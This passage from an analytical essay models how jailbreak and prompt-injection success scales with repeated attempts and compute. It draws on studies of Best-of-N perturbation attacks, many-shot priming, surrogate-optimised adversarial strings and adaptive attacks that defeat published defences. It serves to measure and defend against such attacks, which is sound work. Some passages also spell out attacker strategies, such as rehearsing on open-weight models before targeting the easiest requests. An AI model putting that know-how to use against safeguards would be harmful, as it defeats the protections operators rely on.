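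A cap on reasoning limits spending, but it also limits any protection the reasoning provides. If a company allows 20,000 tokens per answer because some attacks need that much reasoning to detect, an attacker can make it pay for 20,000 tokens on a trivial question. If it lowers the cap to 2,000, a puzzle planted in a web page may use up the allowance before the model has considered whether the rest of the page is safe. A website that protects passwords with a slow hash has a milder version of this problem, since each false login forces it to compute the hash. But every login takes the same amount of computation, so the operator can work out the worst case in advance and limit the number of attempts.

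## How attack success adds up over repeated attempts

The chance of finding a random encryption key grows in proportion to the number of keys tried, so cryptographers can calculate it in advance for any number of tries. To predict how many attempts a jailbreak will take, a company needs a formula relating the number of attempts to the chance of success against its model. Researchers have proposed several, which can give similar estimates for a few hundred attempts but very different ones for a hundred thousand.

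### If every attempt had the same chance

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. As with leaks from a long reasoning chain, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success and 400 give about 98 per cent. Halving the success rate per attempt roughly doubles the number of attempts needed for any given chance of success, so a defence that does this appears to add one bit of security.

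Real attacks do not follow this formula. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking on, the automated attacker succeeded in 7.03 per cent of its attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would almost certainly have broken all of them. But the attacker failed to break 17, so some scenarios must have been much harder than average and others much easier.

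### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to report a different curve. Its attack randomly changes the spelling and capitalization of a forbidden request, sends it to the model, and repeats this until a judge flags a harmful answer or the attempts run out. The attack works through an ordinary interface and does not use failed attempts to guide later ones.

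The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, in the original wording, worked for 0.6 per cent of them. With 100 random variations of each request, the attack succeeded on 41 per cent. The success rate reached 78 per cent after 10,000 variations, but it would have passed 99 per cent after only 1,000 if every request had been equally hard.

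Hughes and colleagues found that the results for many models roughly fitted

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. When most requests have been broken, the left side is close to the share still resisting. That share therefore follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by the same factor.

Curves fitted only to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that the attack eventually broke most often.

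### How a mixture of requests produces a power law

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noticed a puzzle in these results. The probability that every attempt on a single request has failed should shrink exponentially, as in the simple formula. They found that it did in the Best-of-N data, even for models whose average success followed a power law.

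This happens because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a set of requests have a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 0.1 per cent chance. The average is about 5 per cent, and if every request had that chance, 100 attempts on each would break more than 99 per cent of them. In the mixed set, 100 attempts on each break nearly all the easy requests but only about a tenth of the hard ones, or 55 per cent overall.

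Requests in a real set vary in difficulty. After N attempts on each, the attack has broken most requests whose chance of being broken per attempt is well above 1/N and few whose chance is well below it, so the share still resisting is roughly the share with a chance below 1/N. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the resisting share falls as N^(−b) if and only if the share of requests with a chance below p shrinks as p^b for very small p, so the exponent b depends only on the hardest requests.

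This also explains an exception in the original data. Success against Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, grew faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the allowed attempts, so the set contained no extremely hard requests to slow the growth.

### The Beta-mixture law

To turn this into a forecast, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume a particular mixture. They let the chance per attempt vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, whose density at p is proportional to

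p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

A small α means many very hard requests, and a large β means few easy ones. Schaeffer and colleagues had already shown that this distribution gives a power law with exponent α.

1. A request with chance p resists N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N.
2. To average this over all requests, multiply it by the density and integrate over p. The extra factor only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β − 1 + N, so the integral has the same form as before. The share still resisting is B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), where B(α, β) is the integral of p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) from 0 to 1.
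3. For large N, this ratio is close to

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

Feng and colleagues ran simulations with α = 0.4 and β = 4. The average chance of success per attempt is α/(α + β), or about 9 per cent, and the fraction of requests that still resist after N attempts is about 1.69N^(−α). The attack has therefore succeeded on 73 per cent of requests after 100 attempts and 89 per cent after 1,000. If every request had the same 9 per cent chance, the success rate would be over 99.9 per cent after 100 attempts.

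Progress slows because the remaining requests are increasingly hard to break. Under the Beta law, if a request has resisted n attempts, the next attempt has an average chance of α/(α + β + n) of succeeding. In the simulated case, this chance falls from 9 per cent at the start to 0.4 per cent after 100 failures and 0.04 per cent after 1,000.

### Forecasting from 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues tested the law on real attacks. They made 10,000 attempts at each request for every combination of three kinds of attack, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They fitted the law to 100 of those attempts per request and used it to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points.

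The baseline method had a mean error of 12.04 points. It uses each request's own 100 attempts to estimate that request's chance of success, then puts the estimate into the equal-chance formula. A request with no successes gets an estimated chance of zero, so the method predicts that no number of further attempts will succeed. The Beta law avoids this by using the whole set of requests to estimate how many of those with no successes have a small but nonzero chance.

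The Beta distribution itself fitted well in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests had a chance of success close to zero or one. The remaining errors were mostly underestimates of the attacker's success, as in the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues.

A security budget needs the reverse calculation, which gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many would be needed to reach 95 per cent. In three cases they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These errors are all below 0.3 bits, but the longest forecast extended to little more than twice the number of attempts already made.

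The law also means that the strongest attack with one attempt may not be the strongest with many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a language model trained to write hostile endings for prompts did better than random spelling changes on the first attempt. The spelling changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt, and by the thousandth they had broken 93 per cent of requests, compared with 75 per cent for the trained model. Their success grew faster with repeated attempts, with a fitted α of 0.37 against the trained model's 0.16. Which attack takes the least work, and therefore the work factor, can depend on the success rate the defender has in mind.

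Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger reversal on Vicuna, an older open-weight model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led one based on fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 after the researchers limited both to five answers per request. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may explain only part of the change.

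### A power law with a rising exponent

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent is not fixed. The paper borrows a model from physics in which particles escape from a trap by crossing a barrier. Each request has its own barrier, and each random variation of the wording adds a random amount to its height. The chance of a harmful answer falls exponentially with the total height. Averaging over the variations gives each request a single effective height E, so its chance of a harmful answer per attempt is e^(−E).

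The effective barrier heights roughly follow a bell curve, so extremely hard requests are rarer than under the Beta law. The share of requests still resisting falls slowly at first, but the exponent of this decline keeps rising as attempts accumulate. Biroli measured this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, where the exponent rose from 0.33 around 30 attempts to 0.89 around 3,000, with no sign of leveling off.

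To test the barrier model's forecasts, Biroli fitted it to results from up to 100 variations of each of 400 harmful requests, then ran a separate attack with 10,000 variations of each. The paper measures errors in the base-10 logarithm of the share of requests for which no attempt had succeeded. The average error for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was 0.09 with the barrier model and 0.22 with the Beta law, and for the 7-billion version it was 0.09 and 0.29. An error of 0.09 means the predicted share is off by a factor of about 1.2, while 0.29 means a factor of almost two. The barrier model also did better with a stricter judge and on a second set of requests.

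This is good evidence that the exponent rises for these models and this kind of attack, but it is less clear how far the result extends. Biroli tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the attacks added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires white-box access. A smaller test with spelling changes gave similar results.

### Does success eventually grow exponentially?

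*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that attack success grows slowly with the number of attempts, following a power law, when the prompt contains no injected text, but grows exponentially when the attacker adds hostile text. Exponential growth would be worse for a defender, because the model would comply with the hardest requests after far fewer attempts than a power law predicts.

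Biroli also saw growth turn exponential, but attributes it to the limited number of test requests. Once all but the hardest of the 400 requests have been broken, the average depends on that request alone, and the probability that every attempt on a single request has failed shrinks exponentially with more attempts. Biroli checked this by drawing smaller sets at random from the 400. Each followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated the average, which happened sooner in smaller sets. A company that tested its model on a short list of requests could therefore see a sudden collapse in robustness caused only by the length of the list.

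The check is convincing for Biroli's own data, but it does not show that the same thing happened in Halder and colleagues' comparison of attacks with and without injected text. Injected text might also make every request easier, so that the hardest one falls within the range of the test. In that case, both explanations could be partly right.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran use another curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. They plot success against the attacker's computation instead of the number of attempts, since some attacks use far more computation per attempt than others.

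### What the choice of curve is worth in bits

Suppose a company has tested its model with 1,000 attempts per request, and the results match the simulated case, where attacks succeed on 73 per cent of requests within 100 attempts and 89 per cent within 1,000. The company wants to know how many attempts would break 99 per cent of the requests.

If the exponent stays at 0.4, the answer is about 370,000. But the exponent could instead rise by 0.2 with each further tenfold increase in attempts, a little slower than Biroli measured on the 7-billion-parameter model. It would then be 0.6 between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts and 0.8 between 10,000 and 100,000, and the answer would be about 34,000. By assuming a constant exponent, the company would have overestimated its margin by a factor of 11, or about 3.4 bits. Thinking added only a little over one bit in Anthropic's comparisons, so the choice of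 curve could change the estimated margin more than the defence does.

Some requests may also never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues extend their law to cover this case. If 5 per cent of requests are unbreakable, the success rate levels off at 95 per cent. But a test with 10,000 attempts cannot distinguish an unbreakable request from one that usually takes a million attempts to break.

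A cautious defender should plan for the steeper curve, because the forecasts with a fixed exponent have mostly underestimated the attacker's success. Testing with more attempts also helps, but directly checking each extra bit of margin doubles the number of attempts needed.

### Easy requests behind a low average

For many defenders, the requests that are easy to attack matter more than the hard ones. In the simulated case, about one request in seven has a chance of success above 20 per cent per attempt, so four attempts give better than even odds of at least one success. About one in eight has a chance below 0.1 per cent per attempt and needs at least 690 attempts for even odds, so no single number of attempts describes both groups.

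Which group matters depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants the answer to one particular question faces the difficulty of that question, while someone who wants to embarrass the company with any forbidden answer can switch to a new request after each failure. Feng and colleagues show that the equal-chance formula still applies in the second case, with p equal to the average chance of success. At 9 per cent per attempt, ten attempts give a 61 per cent chance of at least one success.

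Attackers can also find out in advance which requests are likely to be easy. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each took, and the rankings were similar for most pairs of models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. An attacker could therefore practise on an open-weight model and then try only the easiest requests on a commercial one. This wouldn't work against a good cipher with random keys, because all the keys are equally hard to find. It does work against passwords, where attackers try the common ones first.

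A low average can also make a defence look more valuable than it is. In the mixed set with chances of 10 and 0.1 per cent, suppose a defence halves the chance for the easy requests only. The average chance per attempt falls by almost half, which looks like a gain of one bit. But after 100 attempts the attack has still broken about 55 per cent of the requests, the same as without the defence. Halving the chance for the hard requests instead would hardly change the average, but would double the number of attempts needed to break them.

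It is unclear which of these effects extra reasoning has, because Hughes, Feng and Biroli and their colleagues did not vary the amount of reasoning. In Anthropic's test of Opus 4.8, all 200 attempts failed in 17 scenarios with thinking on, compared with two with it off, a hint that thinking protects hard cases too. Forty scenarios are too few to fit a curve. Running the same comparison on several hundred would be much more useful to a defender than reporting another average success rate.

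### False alarms over many attempts

If a judge sometimes mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, the chance of recording a false success grows with each attempt. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless answers, with each mistake independent of the others, would record a success on about 39.5 per cent of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Measuring success over 10,000 attempts would require a false-alarm rate far below one in 10,000.

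The same researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, without any jailbreak. A simple check that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success found at least one success for every request. A trained classifier found successes for 80 per cent of requests, and a language model with detailed scoring instructions found them for 50 per cent. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated about 42 per cent. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

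False alarms distort measured attack success most on the hardest requests, where real successes are rare. Biroli labelled 500 answers from the smaller Qwen model by hand and found that only 14 per cent of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79 per cent for the stricter HarmBench judge. Among the labelled answers to the 20 hardest requests, 97 were flagged only by the main judge, and just two of those were harmful. False alarms made up about 1.4 per cent of all answers to these requests, enough on their own to give even odds of at least one recorded success in about 50 attempts.

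This changes the meaning of one of Biroli's results. Under the main judge, the smaller model's hardest request was broken after roughly 100 attempts, and attack success then grew exponentially. Much of that apparent collapse came from the judge's false alarms. Under the stricter judge, five requests were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts. The barrier model predicted the results better than the Beta law under both judges, so the evidence for a rising exponent does not depend on the false alarms.

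Judges also miss harmful answers. Of 96 answers that both judges had passed as harmless, Biroli found three that were harmful. If the same rate held across the roughly 3.8 million such answers in the full test, the judges missed about 120,000 harmful answers, roughly four times as many as they caught. This estimate is very uncertain because the sample is small, but the measured curve could still be too low in some places and too high in others.

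Checking flagged answers by hand removes false alarms but can undercount successful attacks. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request as soon as their judge flagged an answer. If a person later rejected that answer, the request counted as unbroken even though the attack had not used all its attempts. This made success against Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appear to level off. Someone relying on the uncorrected curve might have concluded that the remaining requests were unbreakable.

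### Attempts that teach the attacker nothing

All these laws treat attempts as independent, so a failure does not change what the attacker does next. Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that refine a prompt step by step. An attacker who learns from refusals can raise the chance of success with each attempt, and may need far fewer attempts than these laws predict. The predicted number is therefore an upper limit on how many attempts the best attacker needs, but a security budget depends on a lower limit.

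Even a fixed addition to the prompt can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attack needs. When Hughes and colleagues put many examples of compliance before each request, the number of attempts needed to reach 74 per cent success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. This reduced the security margin by more than four bits, with no change to the model.

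## Whose costs grow faster, the attacker's or the defender's

The cost of an attack depends on both the number of attempts and the price of each one. Extra reasoning can make an attempt less likely to work and, if the attacker pays for the model's tokens, more expensive. The defender pays for the same reasoning on every answer, so whether it is worth buying depends on how fast the attacker's costs grow compared with the defender's.

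### The expected cost of an attack

Let *d* be what the defender spends on computing one answer, and p(*d*) the chance that one attempt succeeds. If every attempt at a request has the same chance, the attacker needs 1/p(*d*) attempts on average. Each attempt costs the attacker a fixed amount *a*, such as the price of running a model that writes prompts or an hour of someone's time. The attacker also pays a share *k* of the defender's spending. The expected cost of one success is therefore

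(*a* + *k* × *d*) / p(*d*).

*k* is about 1 for a customer who pays by the token and for someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. It is 0 in a prompt injection, and for a flat-fee subscriber who hasn't reached their usage limit.

The elasticity of this cost is the sum of two terms:

*k* × *d* / (*a* + *k* × *d*) + e(*d*),

where e(*d*) is the percentage fall in p for each one per cent rise in *d*. The billing term can never exceed 1, and it is small if the attacker's own costs are large. Suppose the reasoning costs 10 cents per attempt. Doubling it raises the price of an attempt from 11 cents to 21 for an attacker whose software writes prompts at a cent each. For one who spends a dollar's worth of time on each prompt, the price rises from $1.10 to $1.20. Billing is therefore a better defence against automated attacks than against skilled people.

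The rest depends on how p(*d*) changes with *d*. If every extra 1,000 tokens halved the chance of success, the elasticity would be about 7 at 10,000 tokens and 14 at 20,000, and would keep rising, which is the kind of gap a cipher has. If p(*d*) were proportional to *d*^(−b), the elasticity would be b at every length, plus the billing term. If p(*d*) were constant, only the billing term would remain, and longer reasoning would be no better than password stretching.

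### Elasticities from published tests

The prompt injection test by Wu and colleagues gives a rough figure. As the reasoning budget of QwQ-32B grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions it followed fell from about 65 to 25 per cent. That is a factor of 2.6 in attack success for a factor of 160 in tokens, so the elasticity before billing is

ln 2.6 / ln 160 ≈ 0.19.

At this rate, one more bit of security would take about 40 times as many tokens, and 20 more bits would take about 10^32 times as many.

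But the 65 and 25 per cent are shares of a benchmark with 500 different instructions, not the chance that repeated attempts at one target succeed. If the extra reasoning mostly stopped instructions that were easy to recognise, it would barely hinder an attacker whose instruction was harder to recognise. Wu and colleagues also used a fixed set of attacks, so a determined attacker might face a lower elasticity.

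Two end points cannot establish the shape of the curve either. An exponential through the same two points would halve the success rate every 11,500 tokens, so 20 bits would take about 230,000 extra tokens, a large but feasible number. Between the end points, the curves differ most in the middle of that range. At 1,000 tokens, the power law predicts that the model follows 42 per cent of the instructions, and the exponential predicts 62 per cent.

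The same calculation works for other tests that report both success rates and token counts. The GPT-5 figures come from the jailbreak test in *Safety Paradox*, and the rest come from Wu and colleagues.

| Model and attack | Reasoning tokens | Attack success | Elasticity before billing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| QwQ-32B, planted instructions | 100 to 16,000 | 65% to 25% | 0.19 |
| QwQ-32B, passcode extraction | 100 to 16,000 | 40% to 20% | 0.14 |
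| Qwen3-8B, harmful requests | 100 to 16,000 | about 30% throughout | 0 |
| GPT-5, single-message jailbreak | 595 to 3,825 | 34% to 52% | −0.2 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, planted instructions, judged by the visible reasoning | 100 to 16,000 | 10% to over 80% | −0.4 |

These elasticities are all far below that of Merkle's puzzles, and even further below RSA's. Billing could raise them by as much as 1 for the passcode and jailbreak attacks, but would not raise them for planted instructions. The largest improvement in *Safety Paradox*, the almost 500-fold fall for GPT-OSS-20B, has no defined elasticity because the comparison starts from zero reasoning.

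### Expensive attacks and cheap ones

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute used in attacks on ten open-weight models. They tried 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten steps per request, and counted the FLOPs for the attack, the target model and a judge. They drew risk-compute curves, which plot the share of requests broken against the average compute used per request. The compute to 50 per cent risk is the amount at which a curve reaches one half. If an attack had not broken half of the requests after ten steps, they recorded this amount as infinite, although more steps might have been enough.

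The table shows the compute that three kinds of attack need to reach 50 per cent risk, in trillions of FLOPs, for three sizes of Qwen2.5. One attack uses the model's weights to search for an adversarial string, testing 128 candidates at every step. Another has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request. The simplest picks at random from eight ready-made ways to disguise the request.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Rise |
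|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search using the weights | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Rewriting by a second model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made disguises | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the defender's computation per token rises about 15-fold. The elasticity of the attacker's computation with respect to the defender's is about 1.1 for the search and 0.4 for the disguises. Most of the 1.1 arises because the search runs the target model more than a hundred times per step, so each step takes far more computation against a larger model, much as each guess takes more computation against a slower password hash.

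An attacker would choose the disguises, so the best estimate of the largest model's work factor is 22.8 trillion FLOPs, or about 2^44. A modern graphics processor can do that much computation in about a second. A defender who tested only the search would overestimate the security margin by four bits.

An attacker can also run the compute-heavy search for hostile strings on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on a surrogate, the smallest Qwen2.5, then tested them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a commercial model with secret weights. The strings succeeded on 15 per cent of requests. The paper's methods section names a larger surrogate, which would mean the attacker saved less compute. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more computation on the surrogate would not have helped much. Up to that point, the compute needed for the search depends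 on the size of the surrogate, which the defender cannot influence.

The compute an attack needs also depends on what the attacker wants. For a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, the compute needed to reach 50 per cent risk differed about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment among those needing the most and cybercrime among those needing the least. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect this is because the training data covered some harms much better than others. A single average across harms would overstate the margin against attackers seeking help with cybercrime.

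More training does not always increase the compute an attack needs. Tulu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The compute needed for the disguise attack rose from 9.2 to 52.4 trillion FLOPs after training on example answers, then fell to 40.9 and 25.7 trillion after two further stages. The final model therefore took about half as much compute to break as the version from two stages earlier.

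These experiments varied the models' size and training but not the length of their reasoning. None of the attacks adapted to a defence, so the costs are best read as upper limits.

### Buying robustness through training

A developer can also use compute to make the model robust before anyone uses it, through adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked examples. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* suggests that even brief adversarial training improves the rate of return on inference compute. Adversarial training also has its own elasticity, which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* for classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as spam and genuine email.

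In each round of training, they attacked the current version of the classifier, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. They then plotted the computation an attacker needed for a 2 per cent success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training, on logarithmic axes, so that the slope of the line is the cost elasticity.

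On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. The slope was even lower for attacks that were not used in the classifier's training. Larger models were more robust when the hostile text moved from the end of the message to near the end, but no model size was reliably robust when it moved to the beginning.

The comparison between model sizes is more encouraging for defenders, because larger models take more compute to attack for a given amount of training. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues treat this as a projection, and no model they tested had reached that point. Size alone was not enough, since without adversarial training, a spam classifier with over 50 times as many parameters as another was sometimes easier to attack.

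In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the public data from these experiments for eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The adversarial training compute needed to bring attack success on the spam task below 10 per cent grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.78). Compute for the original training grew in direct proportion to the number of parameters. Adversarial training therefore took a smaller share of total training compute as models grew, falling from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

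The 0.60 measures how the defender's cost grows with the size of the model. It is not an elasticity of the attacker's cost, because the attack had the same number of steps throughout. It may also be too low, because the smaller models had more rounds of training, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated their costs. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. When the models trained only against random strings, none reached the target against the stronger attack at any cost Canale could measure.

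Both studies concern training compute, and nearly all the models were classifiers that write no reasoning, so the results are not evidence that longer reasoning has a similar elasticity. They do suggest that a developer could spend the money on training instead, because the developer pays for training once, however many answers the model later gives.

### All the traffic, and attacks that work twice

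The formula includes the defender's cost for only one answer, but a real service usually cannot tell which requests are hostile. Suppose a company answers ten million requests a day and adds 10,000 reasoning tokens to each, at $10 per million tokens. The extra reasoning costs 10 cents per answer, or $1 million a day. If 1,000 of the requests are attacks, the company spends $1,000 per attack, while the attacker pays at most an extra 10 cents per attempt.

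Although more traffic raises the price of each bit of security, it does not change the elasticity, because doubling the reasoning doubles the total bill at any volume of traffic. AES users also pay for a longer key on all their traffic, but the extra cost is small. The company could save money by reasoning at length only about suspicious requests, but attackers would then try to make their requests look ordinary.

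The attacker's bill can shrink in a way the defender's cannot. Suppose finding a jailbreak costs *S*, and the attacker then uses it *u* times with a chance q(*d*) of success each time. The cost per success is

(*S*/*u* + *a* + *k* × *d*) / q(*d*).

As *u* grows, the cost of the search becomes a negligible part of the total. Even if long reasoning made jailbreaks a thousand times harder to find, an attacker who used each one a thousand times would spend no more on searching per use than before. Selling or publishing a jailbreak spreads the search cost over still more uses.

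Random keys and salts limit this kind of reuse in cryptography, but a hosted model has no obvious equivalent, because its customers share the same weights. Longer reasoning can also reduce q(*d*). In OpenAI's test with human attackers, it roughly halved the success rate of reused prompts, but about one in five still worked at the highest reasoning level, which is enough for an attacker who already has the prompt.

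Defenders can reuse their work too. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware, points out that one detection rule can protect millions of machines, while attackers have to adapt to each environment separately. However, an attacker can often evade a rule with one small change, such as renaming a program. Defences that compare many independent features of a program's behaviour with normal behaviour are harder to evade, because the attacker has to imitate all of them. A block on one wording of a jailbreak is much more like a single detection rule, because a small change in wording may be enough to evade it.

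How often attackers can reuse a weakness depends on how long it stays open. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws that attract more and more attackers until someone patches them. In this model, the expected number of exploits is finite only if the growth rate of attackers' activity is lower than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and the rate at which they patch them. Suppose attackers' activity doubles every week. If defenders find half of the remaining flaws every five days but take ten days to patch half of those they have found, the expected total grows without limit, and finding flaws faster would not make it finite.

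### Is security now proof of work?

In April 2026, Drew Breunig argued that software security had become a spending contest. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* compares it to the system behind Bitcoin, in which computers make huge numbers of guesses and each computer's chance of winning is proportional to the computation it does. To protect a program, Breunig writes, its owners must "spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them".

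The argument rests on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Breunig puts the price at $12,500 per attempt, or about $42,000 per success. The models were still improving when they reached the token limit.

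Breunig sees no diminishing returns here, which holds only if spending is measured on a logarithmic scale. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rises with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore brings the same improvement, so each further gain of that size costs more than the last. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

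If security works like proof of work, a simple race model can show what the defender would have to spend. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the time an attacker needs to find a flaw as random, with an average inversely proportional to effort, while the defender searches for the same flaw. If the attacker finds flaws at rate x and the defender at rate y, the attacker gets there first with probability x/(x + y). A defender who searches ten times as fast as the attacker still loses one race in eleven. To reduce the attacker's chance to one in a million, the defender has to search about a million times as fast. If speed is proportional to spending, the defender is therefore no better off than with password stretching.

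Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer known as antirez, replied within days that the analogy was wrong. Enough guesses will always solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but a program has a limited number of bugs, and a model that cannot understand a bug will not find it however often it tries. His example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that appears only when several apparently harmless mistakes combine. When he tried weaker models on it, they sometimes pointed to one of the mistakes without understanding why it mattered. He expects the side with better models and earlier access to them to win.

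AISI's results partly support both of them. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that GPT-4o and other older models soon stop improving as they use more tokens, while the newest models keep improving steeply past a million. Extra tokens therefore help only if the model is good enough to use them. A later version of Mythos also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to complete, which suggests that a better model can succeed where more attempts with an old one would not.

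Tokens may not be the defender's main expense. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separates the cost of generating possible bugs from the costs of confirming that they are real and that they matter, preparing a fix and getting a maintainer to review it. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software depends on it, and more inference compute would not get that computer replaced.

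Attackers do not always have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live services. When a defence counted as successful only if it kept the service running, the two sides' results did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The contests lasted 15 minutes, which was often too short for an attack with several stages.

Defenders may also do better as both sides spend more, according to an argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe summarised in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). A defender who spends little will probably miss the flaw that an attacker finds, but one who spends enough can plausibly find every flaw. This fits antirez's point that bugs run out, though it helps only companies that make the investment.

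The security researcher Bruce Schneier also expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them, so attackers can no longer use them. Schneier expects a more dangerous period first, because many systems never receive patches and exploiting a flaw seems easier than fixing it.

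Longer reasoning does not give a language model's defender the same prospect. Mozilla paid once to remove each flaw from every updated copy of Firefox, whereas a company that relies on reasoning to resist a jailbreak pays for that reasoning with every answer, and the jailbreak may still work on a later attempt. Adversarial training is closer to a patch because its effect lasts, but the spam classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained this way were still vulnerable when the attacker moved the hostile text to the beginning of the message.

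## Adaptive attackers and what can be proved against them

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

Cryptographers face adaptive attackers too, but they can often prove that any successful attack would also solve a problem that people have long failed to solve. Researchers have proved a few theorems about defending learned systems, including some about computation at inference. So far, a company can't use any of them to calculate how much work it would take to attack a language model.

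### Twelve defences

The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, chose four kinds of defence. Some add wording to the prompt that stresses which text the model should follow. Some train the model on examples of attacks. Others add a separate filter model, or run a check that relies on information the attacker is not supposed to have.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed candidates, scored the responses and improved the best candidates. In one version, the attacker was a language model that the researchers retrained as the attack proceeded. In keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, they gave this model the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

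The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks in which agents come across planted instructions. The static attack is a single fixed template. The search attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the median covers only the scenarios it broke. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries | Tasks completed |
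|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The defences added very little security when measured in queries. Spotlighting raised the median number of queries from 13 to 14, about a tenth of a bit, and PIGuard raised it to 46, about 1.8 bits. PIGuard's true gain is larger, because the median leaves out the 29 per cent of scenarios that the search failed to break. But an agent with PIGuard completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as one without it.

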